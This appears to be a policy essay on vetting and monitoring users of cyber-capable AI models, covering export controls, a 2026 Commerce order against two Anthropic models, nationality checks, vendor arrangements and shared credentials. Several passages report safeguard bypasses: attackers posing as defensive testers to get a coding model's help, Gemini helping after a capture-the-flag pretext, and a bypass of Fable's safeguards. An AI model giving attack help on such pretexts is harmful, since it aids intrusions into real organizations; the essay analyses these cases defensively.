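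Nobody knows how much the screening misses. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The controls are still useful despite smuggling on this scale, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips, at lower prices, if they could have ordered them openly.

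BIS responded to diversion by widening the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. BIS could not reliably tell smugglers' middlemen from ordinary buyers in those countries, so it required a license for sales to either. An AI developer that loses confidence in its checks may be tempted to impose similar restrictions on all applicants from certain regions.

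### Hidden owners and cloud customers

A listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule exporters call the Affiliates Rule. It extends the license requirements to any foreign company if listed parties together own at least 50 percent of it. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, gives the example of two listed companies that own 35 and 15 percent of a third company. The rule would cover the third company, and also a fourth if the third owned half of it.

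An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a buyer would have to find out how much. If it couldn't, it would need a license to sell to that buyer. That could be a heavy burden, since BIS acknowledges "limited access to accurate ownership data" in some countries.

The rule has never been in effect for long. The US government suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, and BIS has now extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Because the suspension came from trade talks, it is not evidence that exporters couldn't do the checks. BIS still expects exporters to be careful with the affiliates of listed companies. An AI developer that accepts a testing firm's registration number could similarly miss the firm's ties to a listed company.

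In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, which is closer to what AI developers do. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal ignored "market realities" about providers' access to customer information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

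Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. American cloud companies have therefore not had to build the system the rule would require, so the objections remain untested predictions.

The November 2026 chip rule takes a narrower approach to cloud customers. BIS wrote it to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computers in third countries (BIS 2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100 chips.

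A data center therefore has to know where its biggest customers and their parent companies are headquartered, but not the nationality of everyone who logs in. Centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. Checking headquarters is much easier than the check Commerce demanded of Anthropic five months earlier.

### The rule that would have licensed security research

The closest precedent for controlling security tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement's control on "intrusion software". The Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control and then write the controls into their own laws. Its members, then 41, added intrusion software in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents.

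To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's defenses. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it ran someone else's instructions.

The control applied to systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. It did not apply to the intrusion software itself; otherwise it would have covered every victim with a virus on their laptop. But a penetration tester's exploit can fit the same definition as spyware. The technical knowledge behind the exploit could count as controlled technology, so a researcher might need a license to explain a new flaw to a software company abroad.

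#### The 2015 draft

BIS proposed its version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, and almost none of the usual license exceptions would have applied. BIS also planned to refuse most applications for tools that contained or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Security researchers argued that the rule would stop their ordinary work. A company under attack often shares samples and exploit details with specialists in several countries on the same day, but a license takes weeks. Google said it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. At the upper end, Google alone would have filed about as many applications as BIS now decides in a year. Under the deemed-export rule, two Google engineers of different nationalities in the same California office could have needed a license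 to discuss a bug.

Wassenaar rules already in force in some other countries were discouraging research there. In September 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that it usually sponsored, because Japan's rules made it legally difficult to move exploits across borders.

#### The narrower rule

BIS received almost 300 comments and never adopted the draft. In March 2016 the US government agreed to renegotiate the control itself. Talks that year achieved little, but the American delegation brought in security specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first bug bounty programs. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt technology shared to respond to an attack or to disclose a vulnerability to people who can fix it. They also narrowed the control on software and exempted tools limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

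BIS issued an American rule on exports of security tools in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May. The rule includes a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets exporters send controlled tools to most customers without applying for a license.

| Situation | 2015 draft | 2021–2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing exploit details to get a flaw fixed or respond to an attack | License often necessary | Outside the control on technology |
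| Selling a testing tool to a private company in most countries | License, except for Canada | No application |
| Selling to most private companies in China or Russia | License | License, with exceptions for banks, hospitals and some others |
| Selling to government customers in countries of concern | License | License in most cases |
| Selling a tool that the exporter knows someone will use without the system owner's permission | License | License |

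The new version was workable mainly because far fewer people had to apply, not because BIS had found a better way to judge researchers. BIS worked with people who knew the field to identify what defenders do every day, exempted much of it, and still required licenses for the customers and countries that worried it most. The exporter decides whether the exception applies, based on what it knows or has reason to know about the customer.

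Some of the burden remains. Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether a researcher worked for a foreign government before cooperating with them, but BIS kept the restriction.

This history is good evidence that regulators can make a badly drafted control tolerable without removing it. But more than eight years passed between the first Wassenaar decision and the final American rule, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. It is also clearer that the narrower rule spares honest researchers than that it prevents harm, because there is little public evidence on whether it has reduced spyware sales.

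AI developers can copy only part of the solution. When a researcher reports a flaw, the information goes to someone responsible for fixing it, so an outsider can check whether the recipient makes the software. An AI model gives its exploit to the user who asked for it, so a developer that exempted "vulnerability disclosure" would have to trust that user to pass the exploit to the right people.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

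Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a named export. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever they were. The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

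Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's stated reason for the order was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic believed the reason was that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually to stop sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global reported.

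Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night but kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

Security leaders raised an objection similar to the one from 2015. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts in them supported defensive work. She argued that Anthropic could not fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders.

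Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted a second letter that dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for organizations named in an annex. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable stayed under the order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

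On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quoted the announcement, which referred to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable was back online the next day, less than three weeks after the episode began.

By then Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique and promised to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had not developed a way to check its users' nationality. The government first replaced the question of nationality with a list of trusted employers and then dropped it.

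### Why Anthropic did not filter by nationality

Anthropic first said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On June 30, it added that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". So it lacked both reliable nationality data and the time to collect it.

Other accounts often mention only one of these causes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) put more weight on the short notice. The letter supports the second cause, because Lutnick required a license before any further access and gave no grace period. Every answer Fable gave a foreign user after 5:21 p.m. might have been a violation.

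#### What data was missing

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. If Anthropic sorted customers by internet address, it would misclassify a Canadian student in Boston and an American on holiday in Rome.

Even checking passports would not have been enough to tell which users were foreign persons. The United States has about 13 million permanent residents, who carry foreign passports but are not foreign persons under the export rules. Roughly half of Americans have no valid passport, and an ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship. Anthropic would have needed immigration records for some users and birth certificates for others.

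Business customers posed a further problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic would see a request from a customer's software, and only that customer could find out whether the person behind it was a foreign contractor.

This probably explains why Mythos 5 went offline too, although it had few users. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners and knew them well as organizations, but it wouldn't have learned the nationality of each of their engineers that way.

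#### Why nobody had collected it

For years, American companies had little legal reason to collect such data for cloud services. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS took the same view of letting foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it.

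Legal scholars and lawyers therefore doubted that Commerce had the authority to issue the June order. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

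The government withdrew the order before a court could settle the question. But the legal history weakens any claim that nationality checks had already proved impossible. Anthropic had not tried and failed to build them, and it had no clear duty to have them until that Friday evening.

### Could Anthropic have built the check in advance?

Some companies already restrict services by nationality. Amazon runs a separate part of its cloud, GovCloud, for customers who handle export-controlled data. It screens the American organizations that open accounts there, employs US citizens to run it, and leaves customers to decide which of their staff get access. US employers have to record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or another foreigner with permission to work. With enough notice, many of Anthropic's business customers could have sorted their own staff by status, although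 the GM settlement shows they would have needed to do it carefully.

Consumers would have been harder to verify. Suppose 100 million Fable users had tried to prove their status. If the identity check had wrongly rejected 10.5 percent on the first attempt, as the best product in the General Services Administration's study did, 10.5 million would have had to try again. If a tenth of those had then needed ten minutes with a reviewer, the reviews would have taken 175,000 hours, or a year's work for 109 people. A large company could do that work over a year, but not in one Friday night. These figures exclude foreign users, who would have lost access even if every check had worked.

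Anthropic was already using identity checks for other purposes. Gizmodo described speculation in June that the company could use its new age checks to readmit people who proved they were US citizens. Even with the software, each user still has to go through the check, and some will have the wrong documents.

People who think vetting is unmanageable can point out that a leading AI company could not determine its users' citizenship. Citizenship is simpler to establish than whether someone does honest security work, and governments keep records of it. When the government wanted defenders to regain access quickly, it approved a list of organizations instead of checking individuals. That supports the view that vetting works for large employers but leaves most other people out.

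Supporters of vetting have a good answer to much of this. The order covered hundreds of millions of people who had signed up for a general-purpose product, while a vetting program for security workers might cover several hundred thousand who apply because they want access. A developer can collect the information it needs before granting that access, and nobody loses an existing service during the check. The order also gave Anthropic no notice, whereas the November rule gave existing data centers 90 days.

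The June case is therefore strong evidence that a company cannot improvise a check for a mass user base. It did not test eligibility checks, and it is weak evidence about what a company could build with a year's notice. It is even weaker evidence about a check that covers only applicants for a special program.

A similar order could come again. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Even the CVP might not be ready for another order, because Anthropic may still not know which of its vetted users are foreign nationals. Individual applicants can prove their identity with a driver's license, and approved organizations can assign their own seats. Anthropic could ask users their nationality when they apply, but it would then be collecting more personal data in case the government someday demanded it.

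## Whether monitoring and shared responsibility can make up for imperfect vetting

An approved organization can give access to employees whom the AI developer has never checked. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this partly because they keep monitoring what users do. Employers, security vendors and governments also know many of those users better than a developer could. The first check need not be very accurate if monitoring or these other organizations catch the attackers it misses.

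### How fast monitoring would have to work

In the earlier example of a million applicants, a check that stopped 95 percent of malicious applicants approved 50 of them, and one that stopped 80 percent approved 200. Suppose each approved attacker plans to do damage steadily for 20 weeks, and the developer has a 20 percent chance each week of noticing and closing the account. The average attacker would then last:

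(1 − 0.8²⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 4.9 weeks

The 200 attackers who passed the weaker check would be active for about 990 weeks in total with monitoring, compared with 1,000 weeks for the 50 who passed the stricter check without it. In this case, monitoring makes up for the weaker check almost exactly.

But if each attacker needs only one afternoon to get a working exploit, monitoring after the fact doesn't make up for imperfect vetting, and the 200 do four times as much damage as the 50. Better models make this more likely, because an AI agent can finish in hours what used to take a person weeks. OpenAI officials told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with the company more often when someone requests high-risk actions, according to Johnson. That could stop quick misuse if the company can recognize it.

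### Attackers who said they were testers

Attackers have already posed as security workers to get help from AI models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive tests. Google reported the same month that its Gemini model had refused a request from a China-linked attacker, then helped after the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, where players break into systems built for the purpose.

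Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, but not in time to prevent every break-in. The company spent ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims as it went.

These cases are weak evidence about vetted users, because the companies did not describe the attackers as members of a vetting program. Heavy exploit work looks suspicious on an ordinary account, but it is what Anthropic approved a firm with Red Team Access to do. Monitors would need other signs, such as a sudden interest in 30 unrelated organizations, but a large testing firm may have 30 unrelated clients. Threat reports also leave out attackers the companies never noticed.

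The developers describe how they monitor approved users but don't give the results. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page for API customers, explains when the company may suspend access, but not how often it has done so or how many of those suspensions were correct. Anthropic's help page for the CVP says the company may narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations, but also gives no figures. Even a count of closed accounts would not show how much misuse the monitors had missed.

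A developer could measure this by asking a few trusted members to misuse their access in agreed, harmless ways without telling the monitoring staff. It could then record how many the staff caught and how long that took, and replace the invented 20 percent in the calculation above with a measured figure.

### What each control can catch

| Control | Failure it mainly addresses | What can get past it | Cost to honest users |
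|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Stolen account | An owner who lends out the key | Buying keys, and the risk of a lockout |
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen or leaked API key | A thief who acts before the credential expires | Rebuilding automated tools |
| Seat limit | Access shared too widely in an organization | A dishonest person who has a seat | Large teams must leave people out |
| Activity monitoring | Changed intent, dishonest employee | Misuse that looks like ordinary testing | False alarms and less privacy |
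| Data retention | Misuse that shows only over many sessions | Steps the attacker takes with other tools | Clients' secrets sit with another company |
| Withdrawal of access | Further misuse by someone already caught | Exploits the user has saved | Interrupted work when the developer is wrong |

Stolen credentials are a problem for AI services. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of collecting its customers' leaked credentials, using them to get into its AI services and selling the access to others. If a key expires after seven days, a thief can use it for a week at most. In Claude Console, where customers manage API access, Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized users to turn off API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity to get a temporary credential. A bank's cloud team may already use something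 similar, but for a freelancer it is extra work to set up.

Hardware keys and temporary credentials don't stop a user from willingly sharing access. Someone paid to pass the identity check for another person can also hand over the hardware key. The developer would have to notice from the account's activity that someone else was using it.

Seat limits cap the number of people who can share an organization's access, but the organization still decides who they are. It is better placed to do this than the AI developer, because it knows when a tester has resigned or fallen out with a manager and can remove them the same day. But this doesn't help if the organization is itself a front for attackers.

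#### Suspending one user or the whole firm

OpenAI's monitoring of API customers gives employers a strong reason to supervise their staff. Automated systems look for suspicious activity, and OpenAI may suspend access to the model if that activity passes a threshold. If a customer labels each person's requests with a separate code, OpenAI may suspend only the person whose requests were flagged, after human review and warnings. Without those codes, it may suspend the whole organization.

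This also makes false alarms more harmful. If a firm of a dozen testers had not set up the codes, one tester's odd-looking but legitimate job could stop the work of the other eleven. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and may sometimes flag legitimate research. A suspended customer can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. A week is a long interruption for a firm handling a client's emergency, so a wrongful suspension can do as much harm as a late approval.

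#### What monitoring cannot see

A developer that watches every request still doesn't know whether the owner of the target system agreed to the test. OpenAI leaves that check to its customers. Its help page states that vetted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The page tells customers who run AI agents to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, block anything outside it, and pause for human approval when the case is unclear. It also tells them to keep logs and to stop the agent if nobody is available to review its actions.

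Requiring a written scope and approval for attacks protects well against an honest firm's mistakes, such as an agent that accesses the wrong server, but does little to stop a dishonest firm, which would write the scope and approve the attacks itself.

### Users who cannot let a developer keep their data

Some misuse shows only when someone compares many sessions. A user might, for instance, request a tool one harmless-looking piece at a time. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep records, but a testing firm may have promised its clients that nobody else would see their code, and hospitals and government agencies may face legal limits on where they send data.

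Anthropic's exemption from data retention covers only internal work, so a testing firm can't use it for work on clients' systems, where confidentiality often matters most. The planned system for keeping data in a customer's own cloud storage might help such firms, but customers could then delete evidence of their own misuse unless Anthropic can prevent it.

OpenAI offers a different compromise to API customers with zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their requests. Because OpenAI can't study these customers' past sessions, it judges more of their requests on the spot, using added filters that can block a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer. These customers keep their privacy but can expect more of the interruptions that vetting was supposed to reduce.

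### Following one request through a security vendor

Small organizations often have nobody who could use a restricted model safely, so developers also reach them through security vendors. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two kinds of partnership. A vendor can build the model into a product, or have its trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and its analysts review the suggested fixes.

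Suppose a small water utility hires a vendor to test its systems. One request might travel like this:

1. The utility signs a contract listing the systems that the vendor may test.
2. An analyst at the vendor finds a possible flaw in one of the utility's servers and asks the model whether an intruder could use it.
3. The vendor's software sends the request to OpenAI from the vendor's approved account, perhaps with a code that stands for the analyst.
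4. OpenAI's monitoring systems examine the request.
5. The analyst checks the model's answer and sends the utility a finding and a suggested fix.

Each party knows something different:

| Fact | Utility | Vendor | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose server it is | Yes | Yes | Only if the request reveals it |
| Whether the owner agreed to the test | Yes | Yes | It takes the vendor's word |
| Which analyst made the request | Perhaps | Yes | A code at most |
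| What the model answered | Only the finished report | Yes | Yes, though it may not keep a copy |
| Whether other vendors' staff are making similar requests | No | No | Yes |

The vendor is therefore much better placed than OpenAI to check authorization, which is the hardest of the three questions about an applicant. OpenAI can compare activity across vendors, so it might notice one attacker working through several of them. But if a vendor is careless about contracts, OpenAI may never find out.

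A vendor's product is riskier than its staff in one respect, because customers can make requests without going through an analyst. A dishonest customer could use the product against somebody else's system. To reduce this risk, Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and it requires data retention for those products. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

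Cloud companies play a smaller part in vetting. A customer who uses Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft still applies to Anthropic, which links the approval to the customer's cloud account. On one of Google's services, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. The cloud company hosts the model and bills the customer, but Anthropic decides who gets access, so selling through cloud companies does little to reduce Anthropic's vetting work.

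### Reach and accountability

Vendors can reach far more organizations than a developer could review. In September 2026 OpenAI counted "thousands of defenders" in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, and more than 35 products and services from partners. If each of 35 products had 1,000 business customers, they would reach 35,000 organizations, more than 17 times the number of approved organizations and workspaces. The customers would get patches and test results, which are safer to share than the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) stated that access to the models stays with the approved partner.

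It is less clear who answers for a mistake. The same announcement said partnerships "can include" five safeguards, depending on the work: identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight. That doesn't commit every partner to all of them. Anthropic asks a named officer of the vendor to sign off on each service and can expel a vendor that serves customers without approval.

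Vendors also earn money from each customer they accept, which gives them a reason not to ask too many questions. The largest vendors may become hard to punish, because suspending one would cut off thousands of innocent customers. A developer could counter this by auditing a random sample of jobs and asking for the contract behind each one. If a vendor had done 100 unauthorized jobs, an audit of 1 percent of its jobs would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. To hide that job, the vendor would have to forge a contract and have the supposed client confirm it by phone.

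Membership bodies can help in a similar way. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides threat warnings and other help to thousands of US public bodies, such as schools, hospitals and utilities. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help. MS-ISAC can tell a real water utility from a fake one and notice when a member needs help, but it doesn't see what members ask the model.

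A professional body such as CREST could go further by investigating complaints about testers and expelling those who break its rules. Anthropic already accepts CREST accreditation from testing firms, so an expelled firm could lose its access as well as its reputation. But like employers and vendors, these bodies do little for an independent researcher who wants to use the model directly.

### Governments as users

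Governments are easy to identify, so OpenAI has made it simple for them to join. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was still demonstrating GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal defenders. By September it had promised to approve every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body for Daybreak Blue, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). These bodies can request Red separately.

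For Blue, this policy makes the identity check and the eligibility check almost the same, since a town qualifies once it proves its identity. The town is unlikely to attack anyone, but an intruder who had taken over its network might gain its access. Account security and monitoring therefore matter more for these users than closer review of their applications.

Abroad, OpenAI often approves one agency and relies on it to manage the rest. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the alliance's Communications and Information Agency provides access to NATO's core institutions. Those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a month. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 225 billion words, which would take one person more than 9,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 1,600 hours a year.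 Only software can monitor use on this scale, and people can review only a tiny sample of what it flags.

Official users have produced useful results. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two EU cybersecurity bodies had reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed that 95 percent were real. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the system that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik fixed them. These results are good evidence that such users gain a lot from access, but they provide little evidence about whether monitoring would catch a dishonest user.

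Ukraine is a harder case because it is at war. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to its government to defend civilian infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reported that the uses listed by a Ukrainian official included incident response, code analysis and validating vulnerabilities. Ukraine clearly needs the help. According to OpenAI, its national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. But an exploit that validates a flaw in a Ukrainian power company's software may also work against a Russian power company, and a private company can hardly inspect what a state at war does with that exploit. OpenAI could withdraw access, but that might leave hospitals and power stations less protected.

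### Governments as judges of other users

The US government has also begun to help choose who gets new models first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, it told officials to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under the framework, a developer could give the government a new model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

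In practice, the choice may be less voluntary. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. In September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

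The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the trusted-partner program as one of the most sought-after in corporate America. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Government approval could strengthen vetting because officials can consult police and intelligence records that developers lack. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether officials use those records or mainly pick well-known companies, and a refused company has no published criteria to challenge. Broadband Breakfast reported that Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF also saw a risk that a future administration could turn the voluntary process into a system of approvals.

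Governments can also help by checking the developer instead of its users. In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test the model's abilities and safeguards. The same institutes could place testers among the approved users, have them imitate misuse, and publish how many the developer caught. Their figure would be more convincing than the developer's own.

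### One credential for several developers

A tester who wants both Daybreak and the CVP has to pass two sets of checks. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic instead accepted one shared credential. The table compares the two arrangements for the same million applicants, using the original error rates and assuming errors in the two companies' checks are independent.

| Result | Separate checks | Shared credential |
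|---|---|---|
| Applications to review | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attackers approved by at least one company | 98 | 50 |
| Attackers approved by both | 2 or 3 | 50 |
| Honest applicants refused by at least one company | 39,560 | 19,980 |
| Honest applicants refused by both | 400 | 19,980 |

Sharing halves the work and nearly halves the number of attackers who get in anywhere, because each attacker has one chance instead of two. But it multiplies the number of honest people shut out of both programs by 50. The real difference would be smaller because both companies look at much the same evidence, so someone with no employer or published work may fail both checks anyway.

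Other shared systems have had both problems. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, warn one another about people they suspect of fraud. A warning can stay on file for six years, and people wrongly flagged have lost bank accounts and struggled to open new ones. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted certificates from every approved issuer, so one small company's failure endangered people who had never heard of it. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those used by the Dutch government.

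Developers could avoid much of this by sharing facts but deciding separately whom to approve. A common service might confirm that an applicant's face matched a passport and that a certificate was genuine. OpenAI and Anthropic would each decide whether that was enough, so a freelancer refused by one could still try the other without showing a passport twice. Sharing expulsions would protect more people from an attacker who moves from one company to the next, but mistakes in those reports would also do the most damage. The companies could limit that damage by sharing only confirmed misuse, telling the person what they had shared, and letting someone outside both companies hear appeals.
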